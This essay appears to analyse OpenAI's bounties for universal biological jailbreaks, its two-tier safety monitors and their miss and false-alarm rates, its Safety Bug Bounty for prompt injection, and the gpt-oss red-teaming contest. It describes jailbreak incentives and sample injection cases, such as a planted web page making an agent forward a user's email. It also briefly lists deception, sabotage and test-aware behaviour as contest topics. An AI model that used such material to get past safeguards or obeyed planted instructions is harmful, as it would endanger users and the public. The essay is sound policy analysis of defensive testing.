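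Paying only the first winner also discourages useful work. Ordinary bug bounties usually don't pay for a second report of the same flaw, reasonably, because the company already knows about it. But two universal jailbreaks may exploit quite different weaknesses, and OpenAI would want to know about both. Under the rules of the first three rounds, the second team had no claim to the main prize, however different its discovery was, so everyone else had little reason to continue once somebody had won.

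Rolling admission favored teams that OpenAI accepted early. In the GPT-5.5 round, a team admitted at the start had 90 days to test, while one accepted on the last day for applications had 35, and by then a rival might already have won.

Another problem is that the discretionary awards give teams a reason to delay reporting partial jailbreaks. Suppose a team's prompt clears four of the five questions. If the team reports it immediately, OpenAI may or may not pay, and may fix the weakness before the team can develop it into a full jailbreak. Waiting preserves the team's chance at the main prize, but OpenAI keeps offering the model to the public without knowing about the weakness. A published minimum award for partial jailbreaks would reduce this problem at little cost.

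Weak incentives would also make an unclaimed prize hard to interpret. The safeguards might have held against excellent testers, or such testers might have skipped the challenge for better-paid work.

### The case for the design

Under the main rule, OpenAI sets one task and pays a fixed sum to whoever completes it first. This deals with its 2023 objection that jailbreaks are not separate bugs. OpenAI also knows the most it can owe in main prizes, which it would not know if it paid for every jailbreak.

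Because the bounty requires a single prompt entered in a clean chat, it rewards attacks that other people could easily reuse. A prompt anyone can paste is easier to pass on than a jailbreak that depends on one tester's patience and skill over a long conversation. The drawback is that the bounty mostly doesn't cover attacks that unfold over several messages, so OpenAI has to test for those in other ways.

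OpenAI also has good reasons to keep the contest private. Publishing the questions would reveal which biological information it considers worth protecting, and an open contest would encourage thousands of strangers to seek it. OpenAI would then struggle to tell contestants from people who really wanted the answers, which is easier with a small group of known participants.

OpenAI also looks for jailbreaks with its own red-teamers, who can often read a model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. This gives them a large advantage over an outside attacker. Entrants using Codex Desktop are probably closer to a real attacker's position. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort". A prize for outsiders is a sensible way to measure that effort, if OpenAI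 tracks the hours they spend.

These arguments support vetting, secret questions and a single demanding task, but they don't justify keeping the grading rules from applicants. OpenAI could keep its questions secret and still publish how accurate an answer must be, how often a prompt must work and what a near miss is worth.

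## Why did OpenAI start paying for biological jailbreaks?

OpenAI barely explained in its announcements why it began to pay for biological jailbreaks. The system card for ChatGPT agent, published the day the first challenge opened, gives more information. OpenAI was releasing a model it thought might help novices make biological weapons, and it counted the bounty among its reasons for considering the release safe enough. By then it also had monitors it could fix when someone reported a jailbreak, so these reports were more useful than in 2023. Competition and public pressure may have played a part, but there is little evidence for that.

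### What has OpenAI said?

OpenAI introduced the first challenge as part of its "ongoing efforts to strengthen our safeguards for advanced AI capabilities in biology". It repeated the phrase for the GPT-5 round and again in July 2026 for the permanent program. It did not mention the 2023 exclusion of jailbreaks in any of these announcements.

OpenAI explained more fully in the system card that it wanted to find out whether a universal jailbreak could override the model's biological safeguards after release, so that it could learn from any such jailbreak and quickly fix the weakness.

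The bounty was also part of OpenAI's public argument for releasing ChatGPT agent. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release a High model, such as this one, until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. OpenAI acknowledged that somebody might discover an unknown universal jailbreak once the model was in public use, but it considered this risk "sufficiently minimized", mainly because such jailbreaks would be hard to find and because it could ban people who sought prohibited biological content. It also expected to discover and respond to "publicly discovered jailbreaks" through the bounty and its repair program.

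At that point the bounty had not found anything. Testing began twelve days after the release, so OpenAI was counting on reports it hoped to receive. It is also odd to expect a private contest under an NDA to find jailbreaks that people have discovered publicly. OpenAI's monitoring of social media, which feeds the same repair program, seems better suited to finding those.

The bounty was probably never one of the main safeguards. On 9 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced the permanent program, it also published the GPT-5.6 system card, which has a long section on safeguards that doesn't mention the bounty. In that section, OpenAI relied on more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, and on testing by four private organizations and UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces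 a program for developers of biological defenses and reviews the company's work on biological safety since 2025. It lists evaluations, monitoring, expert red teaming and security controls, but no bounty.

### Did the model's capabilities prompt the bounty?

The dates fit this explanation. On 18 June 2025, a month before the first challenge, OpenAI published the post predicting that upcoming models would reach the High level in biology. It argued that it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. The post describes refusal training, monitors, action against accounts, red teaming and security controls, but doesn't mention a bounty.

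It does describe a problem that a bounty could help solve. Most expert red-teamers know too little biology to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience of getting past a model's defenses. OpenAI was using both groups and pairing them for the most sophisticated tests. A contest with set questions is another solution, because OpenAI chooses the questions and judges the answers, so a skilled jailbreaker doesn't need to recognize a dangerous answer. OpenAI has not given this as a reason for the bounty, but it would explain why the first challenge was open to people who knew little biology.

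OpenAI acknowledged that the evidence for treating ChatGPT agent as High was mixed. It had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But it argued that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model across it.

The test results show why the decision was a close one:

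- On questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory protocol, ChatGPT agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but still below the median PhD scientist, who got 42%.
- On virology troubleshooting, it did no better than earlier models, though even the older GPT-4o had beaten the average human score of 40%.
- On ten very hard questions that required long searches of the scientific literature, it answered four correctly. OpenAI's o3, an earlier model, averaged 1.5.

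SecureBio, which ran the last of these tests, had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison favored the newer model. Ten questions is also a small sample. But the result is what you would expect from a model whose main advance was the ability to search many sources and combine them.

Finding the right paper and connecting it to three others takes time and knowledge, and a novice is short of at least one of those. A model could therefore help a novice even if, as a common objection holds, it only gives people information they could have found by searching. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, acknowledged that objection at the time. OpenAI had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that would not refuse. The experts thought it might compress days of research into minutes.

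The same experts also found that the model gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. An inexperienced user would still need laboratory skills and good judgment. They thought the real danger was a resourceful novice willing to keep trying.

OpenAI was right to be cautious on this evidence, because the harm from wrongly treating a model as safe could be enormous, whereas wrongly classifying it as High would mean some unnecessary refusals for biologists.

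A comparison with o3 strengthens the link between the High decision and the bounty. By June 2025 OpenAI had put early versions of the same monitoring and enforcement around o3, which it judged to be below High, but it offered no biological bounty for that model. So monitoring alone did not lead OpenAI to pay for jailbreaks, and the bounty arrived only with a High model. The next round fits this pattern, since OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, again as a precaution.

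### Could OpenAI now repair a jailbreak?

In 2023 OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behavior are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. By 2025 part of its defense was outside the model, where engineers could fix problems more directly.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a biology-only version of the two-tier monitor that it later used for GPT-6 Astra. The first tier, a fast classifier, passes anything about biology to the second, a slower reasoning model that compares the agent's response with a list of categories. The main categories are help with weapons, detailed help with risky research that also has legitimate uses, and general scientific explanation. The system checks what the user types, what the agent sends to outside tools, and the final answer.

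This arrangement uses less compute than running the reasoning model on everything. Most conversations have nothing to do with biology, so the fast classifier lets them through. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 95% of biological content, which means it also sends some unrelated material to the second tier.

Suppose the bookseller from the earlier example adds a second program that checks every answer before the customer sees it and blocks any that names a murderer. A cleverly worded text may still get the chatbot to name the murderer, but the answer must also get past the second program. If a reader reports a text that does both, the bookseller has a definite job to do. He runs the text to confirm that it works, finds out why the second program missed the answer, changes that program and runs the text again. He also keeps the text to try on every later version.

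OpenAI's repair process is similar. Reports come from the bounty, social media and suspicious biological conversations in ordinary use. A team assesses each report, and may reproduce the jailbreak and confirm that the monitors missed it. The team can then patch the monitors, update the safety tests and decide whether to retrain the model.

A jailbreak report can stay useful long after the original weakness is gone, because OpenAI reuses old jailbreaks in later tests. It tested the second-tier monitor on a deliberately difficult set of examples that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a similar check of GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing.

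OpenAI also had recent experience of making such repairs. OpenAI later said that from May 2025, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks of the company's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them in response, and UK AISI tried again. The two teams met about once a week. When the first bounty opened in July, OpenAI knew it could act on such reports.

This only partly answers the 2023 objection. OpenAI can now treat an individual jailbreak much like a bug, but blocking it doesn't stop people from finding another. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" in the GPT-6 Astra system card. Its ability to respond to individual jailbreaks also isn't entirely new, since in 2023 it had apparently weakened some of the GPT-4 jailbreaks within a week.

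Fixing the invoice page in the first example didn't affect the shop's honest customers, but a stricter biology monitor is also likely to block more legitimate work. On the difficult test set, the second-tier monitor caught 84% of the responses it should have caught, but about 35% of the responses it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer dangerous answers. If it kept tightening the monitor after every report, the product would get steadily worse for biologists.

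The ability to repair monitors is a good explanation of why OpenAI could use a jailbreak report in 2025, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted only universal jailbreaks.

### Why pay for a universal jailbreak?

That part of the design comes from OpenAI's threat model, its account of who might misuse the model and how. OpenAI worked with outside experts to break a biological attack into stages and find the "critical steps". An attacker can't skip these steps, different kinds of attacker have them in common, and AI's help with them would be central. OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to keep returning to the model over a long period.

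OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that it was "less concerned about a single model response bypassing one defensive layer" because it thought an attacker would probably need repeated troubleshooting, tailored to whatever had just gone wrong. Frequent refusals and bans would seriously hinder that process.

Some invented numbers show how much difference a universal jailbreak could make. Suppose an attacker needs 40 prohibited answers, and each attempt to get one carries a 1% chance of a ban. With a universal jailbreak that works every time, he makes 40 attempts, and his chance of finishing without a ban is:

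0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

If he instead has to find a new jailbreak for every answer, and each takes ten attempts, he makes 400:

0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

He could open another account after a ban, though OpenAI tries to detect people who do this. Even so, a universal jailbreak turns a project that would almost certainly be interrupted into one that probably wouldn't be. It also saves him the time he would have spent looking for new jailbreaks.

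The first challenge closely matched this reasoning. OpenAI described it as a "ladder" of several steps that a researcher had to complete with a single jailbreak strategy. OpenAI also said that preventing universal jailbreaks was the core of its work on the agent's biological safeguards.

The reasoning is strongest for novices, who need help with nearly everything. But OpenAI's threat model also includes a second pathway, in which the model helps experts create or modify known threats. An expert stuck at one point may need only one good answer, which a narrow jailbreak could provide. OpenAI presents the need for repeated help as a hypothesis, and it seems weaker for experts. The bounty has nevertheless moved further toward universal jailbreaks, since OpenAI no longer offers a fixed prize for several prompts that work together.

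The threat model also doesn't explain why OpenAI went to outsiders. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had already asked 16 experienced red-teamers, all with relevant PhDs, to look for universal jailbreaks. But the bounty could bring in people OpenAI didn't already know and give them a reason to keep looking after the release.

### Was OpenAI responding to outside pressure?

Anthropic had already run bounties for universal jailbreaks of its own models, so OpenAI had an example to follow. Anthropic had also introduced new precautions when it released Claude 4 in May 2025, because the model might help spread biological and nuclear threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

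The order of events is consistent with imitation but doesn't prove it. Both companies' models were improving at about the same time, and both companies were worried about the same kind of misuse, so they could have reached similar policies mostly independently.

OpenAI's promises to governments are a weaker explanation. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for the Paris summit that February, reports on commitments from the AI summits at Bletchley in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. Those commitments may have made a bounty easier to approve inside the company, but they don't explain why it began in July 2025.

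There is also little sign of legal pressure. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* credited the company for its precautions but objected that the public was relying on the "good graces" of AI companies to take them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules, came out after the first bounty. Legislators and regulators were already working on such rules in the summer of 2025, so OpenAI may have had them in mind, but it has not connected them to the bounty.

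Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. For at most $35,000 in main prizes, OpenAI could truthfully say it had invited outsiders to attack its new safeguards, while the NDA let it control what they revealed. In the system card, OpenAI even calls the program a "public bug bounty", although only selected researchers could enter. But if OpenAI had mainly wanted publicity, it would probably have promoted the results more, or at least mentioned the program in the GPT-5.6 card. The bounty may well have helped OpenAI's reputation even if that wasn't why OpenAI ran it.

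### A reversal or an exception?

OpenAI's decision to treat its model's biological capability as High is the best-supported explanation for when the bounty began and why it concerned biology. The threat model explains why OpenAI required a single prompt to work on every question, and because its monitors could be repaired, OpenAI could use a winning entry to fix them. OpenAI's documents support all three explanations, but it has never presented them together as its reasons for paying.

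Most of this is compatible with what OpenAI wrote in 2023. The biological challenges have a pass mark, and OpenAI has a team ready to work on any jailbreak that reaches it. OpenAI could therefore describe the bounty as an exception for the rare jailbreaks that its old objection doesn't fully cover.

OpenAI did change its mind on two points. Its earlier policy took no account of harm outside its own services, but it now offers the bio bug bounties because jailbreaks could harm people who may never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI also pays for a universal jailbreak while accepting that there will be others. This is close to the view Brundage and colleagues put forward in 2020, that information about a flaw can be worth buying even without a complete fix.

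The change was narrow, as OpenAI has announced no equivalent prize for cyber jailbreaks. Yet by July 2026 it was also treating several models as High in cybersecurity, had put the same two-tier monitor on them and was concentrating on universal jailbreaks for much the same reason. In September it judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. The reason for the missing prize may be that it would have taught OpenAI little, because UK AISI, with special access to the safeguards, was often finding universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, given the size of the biological prizes.

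## Does OpenAI now pay for jailbreaks in general?

OpenAI does not pay for jailbreaks in general. Its public programs still exclude them, and the jailbreak bounties it has described publicly all concern biology. But since March 2026 it has paid the public for some other flaws in how its models behave, mainly ones that let an attacker harm another user or OpenAI. It also held one open contest, on a model anyone can download, in which jailbreaks could win.

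### Higher rewards and the same exclusion

In March 2025, four months before the first biological challenge, OpenAI raised the top reward in the Security Bug Bounty from $20,000 to $100,000. The new maximum was for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings", according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), which doesn't mention jailbreaks.

The most OpenAI will pay before bonuses is still $100,000, as Pogorelec reported. The $172,000 maximum of November 2026 includes bonuses, among them a multiplier for high-quality reports and a loyalty scheme.

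Rewards for conventional security flaws rose more. A critical flaw of this kind in ChatGPT, Codex or the API can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, compared with a usual limit of $6,500 for the highest priority level in 2023.

Between the two increases, in November 2025, OpenAI repeated the exclusion in a policy on CVE numbers, the standard IDs for known software flaws. It ruled out assigning them to "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. Testers had begun competing for $25,000 in the GPT-5 round two months earlier, so OpenAI was offering a large prize for a jailbreak while not classing jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities.

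However, the CVE policy is weak evidence of who gets paid. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers, so it probably wouldn't number a bug like the one that exposed ChatGPT customers' data in 2023, even though the Security Bug Bounty exists for such bugs. People use the numbers to check whether they have installed a fix, and ChatGPT users have nothing to install when OpenAI retrains a model.

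The policy's disclosure terms differ more from those of the biological challenges. OpenAI promises that once it has fixed or sufficiently reduced a security flaw, it will work out a timetable for publication with the person who reported it. It has published no such promise for biological jailbreaks, which remain under the NDA.

### What does the Safety Bug Bounty cover?

The Safety Bug Bounty runs on Bugcrowd under the Security Bug Bounty's rules, with several additions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. It covers:

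- attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent and works at least 50% of the time
- an agent taking disallowed actions on OpenAI's website at scale
- other harmful actions by an agent, if the harm is plausible and material
- leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about a model's reasoning
- ways around bans, account restrictions or controls on automated use.

The 50% rule spares OpenAI from investigating attacks that are hard to reproduce, but it also excludes some dangerous ones. Suppose a planted review hijacks 5% of the agents that read it. If 10,000 agents read it, about 500 will follow its instructions, yet the attack is far below the threshold.

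OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of test runs either. If the triager runs each attack ten times and the runs are independent, chance could decide whether a borderline attack passes. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would still reach five successes about 37% of the time, while one with a true rate of 60% would fall short about 17% of the time.

Two of the categories come close to the jailbreaks that OpenAI excludes. One covers proprietary information, which for OpenAI includes some information about a model's reasoning, so a prompt that gets the model to reveal it is a lot like a jailbreak. The other covers ways around bans, which are one of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. People can seek a public reward for getting around a ban, but usually not for getting around a refusal.

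To earn the top reward of $7,500, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps for dealing with it, SecurityWeek reported. OpenAI decides the amount. In the program's first few days, OpenAI rewarded two reports, paying an average of $500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. By then the Security Bug Bounty had rewarded 417 reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was $590.95. Two payments are too few to show what the safety program usually pays.

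### Why pay for prompt injection but not jailbreaks?

OpenAI's 2023 objection applies to prompt injection almost as well as to jailbreaks, since a planted instruction can also be reworded endlessly, so it can't fully justify treating the two differently.

OpenAI hasn't explained the difference, but a likely reason is that prompt injection has a victim and OpenAI can check the damage. If a planted instruction makes an agent forward someone's email, a reviewer can set up a test account, run the attack and see whether the email arrives. With a jailbreak, the reviewer has only the model's answer and must judge whether somebody could later use it to do harm. OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2023, when it said it would reward issues with a model's output only if they had a verifiable effect on its services.

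Agents are also easier to protect with safeguards outside the model. An engineer can make an agent ask the user before it sends any email, which would stop many differently worded attacks at once.

This is a decent argument for starting with prompt injection. But the biological challenges show that OpenAI can also test jailbreaks against a fixed set of questions and pay for the ones that pass. It could do the same for other serious harms, though it would have to write the questions and judge the answers.

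### The case-by-case clause

OpenAI may still reward reports of flaws outside the listed categories if the researcher identifies "direct paths to user harm" and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

The second condition echoes OpenAI's 2023 objection that model safety issues aren't discrete bugs. Under the new clause, OpenAI may pay a researcher for showing that a particular problem has a discrete fix.

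Recommending a discrete remedy for a jailbreak is hard for an outsider. Suppose a reader discovers that the bookseller's filter for murderers' names works on his website but not in his phone app. She can recommend that he turn it on in the app. If she instead finds a wording that gets past the filter everywhere, she may have nothing better to suggest than blocking that wording, because she can't see how the filter works or how he trained the chatbot.

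It isn't clear whether the clause can ever cover a jailbreak. OpenAI first put jailbreaks out of scope without qualification. It then excluded general content-policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact". Its examples were jailbreaks that produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. The second exclusion would be unnecessary if the first covered every jailbreak, so OpenAI may have meant to leave room for serious ones. But it may have only wanted to discourage the most common bad reports.

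"User harm" is ambiguous too, because if a user gets instructions for a weapon, the likely victims are other people. A researcher with a dangerous jailbreak could reasonably ask OpenAI to consider it, but would be unwise to spend weeks on one in the hope of payment.

### The gpt-oss contest

OpenAI had already paid outside its bounties for flaws in a model's behavior. On 5 August 2025, a week after testing began in the first biological challenge, it released two open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. They came with the permissive Apache 2.0 license, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

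The same day, OpenAI opened a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, to find new safety problems in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported a prize fund of $500,000. *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), a copy of the rules, lists ten prizes of $50,000, each twice the main biological prize at the time.

Entrants had three weeks to submit up to five problems. They could examine the model's internal workings but not retrain it. The suggested topics included deception, sabotage, data leaks and models that behave differently when they detect a test. The judges included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception.

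The judges scored each problem from 0 to 10 on five criteria: severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. This addressed two difficulties that jailbreaks had posed for the 2023 program. OpenAI now had a severity scale for model behavior, from trivial effects to catastrophic harm. The judges also didn't have to decide whether similar reports described one flaw or several, because they could give an exact duplicate 0 for novelty, a simple variation 1 and a substantially new method 5.

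The contest drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 ranked entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). The prize money was no more than about $830 per entry, compared with about $7 in credits in the 2022 feedback contest.

Jailbreaks did well in the gpt-oss competition. MCML, a German research center, reported that a team including one of its members had reached the top 20 with work on subverting safety guardrails. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes the closing workshop, where fifteen teams presented. His favorite project was a jailbreak that also worked on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. It isn't clear whether either team won money, because there were only ten prizes and teams with honorable mentions also presented. Holistic AI, a company that did announce a top-ten place, emphasized the risks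 of agents built on the model.

OpenAI had less reason for secrecy in the gpt-oss contest than in the biological challenges. Anyone could download the model and attack it, so keeping the contest private would have protected little. OpenAI had also trained versions of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace said these versions did worse than o3, which was below the High level.

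In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but objected that OpenAI asked only for new vulnerabilities without making clear which ones it already knew about, whether it had dealt with them, or how it would act on the findings. Weedon also pointed out that OpenAI can't enforce safeguards on an open-weight model or withdraw access to it after release.

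The objection about follow-up is reasonable, but the contest is a clearer break with OpenAI's 2023 reasoning than the biological bounties are, because OpenAI paid for information about flaws it couldn't repair in copies people had already downloaded. It expected to reuse the findings as tests and to build stronger defenses from them. Still, this was a single three-week contest on one model, and it didn't create a standing reward for jailbreaks of ChatGPT.

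### Which program would pay for what?

The six reports below are invented. The amounts are the published maximums as of November 2026 for the security program, July 2026 for the biological program and March 2026 for the safety program.

| Report | Likely payer | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt makes ChatGPT insult the user | Nobody | Clear |
| GPT-5.6 answers one prohibited biological question, once | Probably nobody | Doubtful |
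| One prompt defeats the whole biosafety challenge on GPT-5.6 | Bio Bounty Program, $50,000 | Clear for an admitted tester |
| One prompt gets GPT-5.6 to help with many kinds of cyberattack | Probably nobody | Doubtful |
| A web page makes a user's agent send her email to a stranger | Safety Bug Bounty, up to $7,500 | Clear if it works at least half the time |
| A software flaw lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account | Security Bug Bounty, up to $30,000 before bonuses, or $100,000 if exceptional | Clear, though the amount depends on severity |

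Whether OpenAI would pay for a single biological answer is doubtful and depends on what the model revealed and who obtained it. If the answer is in any textbook, the public program excludes it. If it is dangerous, the reporter could try the case-by-case clause, but one lucky reply doesn't point to a specific fix. A tester already in the Bio Bounty Program might get a discretionary award for a partial win, though one answer may well be too little for that.

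Even a universal biological jailbreak doesn't automatically earn a reward if the person who finds it is outside OpenAI's private program. She could apply to the program and submit the prompt if admitted, but OpenAI might reject her or fix the weakness before admitting her.

The universal cyber jailbreak has the strongest claim to an unpublished reward because it could do serious damage, unlike a prompt that only produces rude language. In March 2026 OpenAI also gave biology as an example of the harms its private campaigns covered, so they may have covered others. A finder who wasn't invited to a private campaign would have to rely on the case-by-case clause.

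A report about the stolen email could end up in either public program. If the agent obeyed the planted text, the report belongs in the Safety Bug Bounty. If the attack worked because a connection to the email service failed to check permissions, it may be a conventional security flaw, for which the maximum reward is much higher. Quinn listed access beyond a user's permissions under the safety program, but OpenAI's announcement directs such reports to the security program. OpenAI's teams can move a report between the two, whichever one the researcher chose.

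## What has been reported about the results?

OpenAI has published the rules and prizes for its biological challenges, but the results are missing from the documents where a reader would expect them. Its July 2026 announcement doesn't include the number of entrants or any winners, payments or fixes. The safeguards sections of its July, August and September 2026 system cards don't mention the bounty. These documents don't show whether anyone has ever won a prize. OpenAI has a good reason to keep winning prompts secret, but it could publish totals without helping attackers much.

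### The record of each round

OpenAI announced each of the first three rounds before testing began, so those announcements contain no results from the rounds they introduced. By the time it announced the GPT-5 round in September 2025, people had been able to test ChatGPT agent for 38 days, but OpenAI did not say how that round was going. It invited applicants in much the same words as before and then gave the new rules.

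Ten weeks into the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI published the July 2026 announcement, which mentions "past applicants" to that round and promises to tell "our researchers" about changes in scope. So people had applied, and OpenAI had apparently admitted some of them. OpenAI put the July text at the GPT-5.5 round's web address, so that page now has an invitation to the next round rather than results.

| Round | Entrants | Wins, payments and repairs | Most OpenAI could owe in fixed prizes |
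|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | No figure | None reported | $35,000 |
| GPT-5 | No figure | None reported | $35,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | Some applicants, no figure | None reported | $50,000 |
| Bio Bounty Program | Some researchers, no figure | None reported | $50,000, or more if several people can win |

If each fixed prize could go to only one winner, OpenAI may have paid between $0 and $120,000 for the first three rounds. It could also have made smaller awards for partial wins.

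The system cards add no results to those in the table. In the July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports what several other groups of testers found and how it responded, but doesn't mention the bounty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the versions released on 6 August, refers readers to the July card for an account of the safeguards. The September card for GPT-6 Astra has a long section on safeguards, which doesn't mention the bounty either.

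*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the seven highlights that open OpenAI's November card on GPT-6.2. One is a drop in resistance to jailbreaks, but none concerns the bounty. The card is long, so the bounty could still be mentioned later in it. A result could also appear in a participant's online profile or in the cards for the models between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's staff may know much more. The safeguards section of the July card is a public summary of an internal report that the company's Safety Advisory Group used to assess GPT-5.6. OpenAI omitted some details from the summary that attackers could use. The internal report may well cover the bounty.

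Repairs are especially hard to trace. In the July card, OpenAI doesn't say who reported the jailbreaks it repaired. OpenAI also checked GPT-6 Astra against old jailbreaks and found no material loss of resistance. Some of those jailbreaks could have come from the bounty, but the card doesn't give their origins.

The published safety scores are not a reliable measure of the bounty's effect. For example, on a test of biological requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for safe answers rose from 0.911 in the July version to 0.945 in the August one, which came out ten days after the GPT-5.5 round ended. But OpenAI describes the two versions as "on par", and it changes a model for many reasons between releases. The test also covers only the model's own refusals, without the monitors around it.

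### What do the July 2026 changes imply?

On 9 July OpenAI doubled the main prize and made the program permanent. The changes would make sense whether the safeguards had held or failed.

A larger prize and a permanent program with rolling applications could follow from several different results. If nobody won, OpenAI might have offered more money and left the contest open because it still wanted to know whether a universal jailbreak existed. If somebody won with a prompt that OpenAI's own testers had missed, the company would have learned that outsiders were worth paying, and might have made the program permanent for that reason. If only a few capable teams entered, a larger prize and rolling applications would be an obvious way to attract more.

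The changes may have had nothing to do with results. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on the same day, eleven weeks after opening applications for the GPT-5.5 round. When new models arrive that quickly, running one continuing program is simpler than collecting new applications for each model.

There is weak evidence that nobody had won the GPT-5.5 prize by 9 July. OpenAI raised that prize along with the one for GPT-5.6, when the GPT-5.5 round had only 18 days left. Under the original rules, only the first universal jailbreak could win the main prize, so raising it after a win would have been pointless unless OpenAI had also decided to pay later winners. The evidence is weak partly because OpenAI dropped the word "first" from the July announcement, and partly because it may simply have wanted the same prize for both models. It also doesn't cover the two earlier rounds or the last 18 days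 of this one.

### Is silence a sign that the safeguards held?

If anything, silence is slight evidence of the opposite, because companies have more reason to publish flattering results than embarrassing or dull ones. OpenAI did publish a flattering result from other testers, reporting in the GPT-6 Astra card that four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria.

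Some invented numbers show how little this should change anyone's mind. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities for a round: many strong teams tried and failed, somebody won, or too few serious teams took part for the result to mean much. Suppose also that the chance of OpenAI saying nothing is 60% in the first case, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. After hearing nothing, the probability that many strong teams tried and failed is:

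0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.26

OpenAI's silence raises the probability that somebody won only from 0.33 to 0.35. Different guesses would give different answers, but silence is weak evidence if OpenAI would probably have kept quiet whatever the result.

An announcement that nobody had won would not settle much by itself either. Suppose the safeguards are weak enough that each serious team has a 10% chance of beating them, independently of the others. With five teams, the chance that all of them fail is:

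0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

With fifty teams it is:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

Five failures would therefore be quite likely even if the safeguards were that weak, but fifty would be strong evidence that they were stronger. Only teams that seriously tried should be counted, and there could be far fewer of those than OpenAI accepted, since some people presumably sign up, spend an evening on the problem and give up.

A win would also be hard to interpret without knowing how long it took. A team that won in an afternoon would have exposed a serious weakness. But if the only winner had needed 1,000 hours, OpenAI could fairly say it had met its aim of making universal jailbreaks slow and difficult to find.

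### The dispute over the NDA

Participants can't fill these gaps themselves, because the NDA covers both their findings and their prompts. The GPT-5.5 round had the same terms, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*.

One objection is that outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has repaired a weakness. Suppose the bookseller from the earlier examples pays a reader for a text that makes his chatbot reveal the ending of every novel, then announces that he has fixed the chatbot. The reader changes a few words of the text and finds that it still works. If she has signed an agreement like OpenAI's, she can tell the bookseller but not his customers, who can't run the test themselves because they don't have the text. This is a real concern with jailbreaks because repairs are often partial, as they were for Kumar's GPT-4 prompts in 2023.

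The agreement also appears to cover failed attempts, which could be more useful than successful ones. If fifty teams each spent 100 hours and failed, that would be direct evidence of how hard the safeguards are to beat. Researchers could also learn from attempts that nearly worked. Currently, a new team may spend weeks on an approach that ten others have already found useless.

Another objection is that a participant can't warn other developers. A universal jailbreak for one model may work on another. In the gpt-oss contest, one team's jailbreak also worked on o4-mini, but OpenAI made both models, so this is only modest evidence that jailbreaks transfer between companies. An entrant who suspected her prompt would defeat a rival's safeguards might break her agreement by telling the rival. OpenAI could pass on the warning itself, but it has not promised to in its published rules.

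Katie Moussouris objected that the NDA in the 2023 program would put off the best researchers. Her objection applies strongly to the biological challenges too, because someone who fails may earn nothing and still has to keep quiet. If this puts off the most capable testers, a round without a winner is less reassuring.

OpenAI has not publicly defended the NDA in any detail, but it has defended similar secrecy elsewhere. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it has not published its scenarios for new kinds of biological threat because they may be information hazards, meaning accurate information that could help someone do harm. Prompts that defeat biological safeguards, and the answers they produce, are clearly information hazards.

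The argument for keeping jailbreak prompts secret, even after a repair, is strong. Researchers can usually publish an ordinary security flaw once the company has fixed it, because the details are then mostly harmless. But a slightly reworded jailbreak may get past the repair, or the original may work on another company's model. The model's answers would also remain dangerous even if the prompt never worked again.

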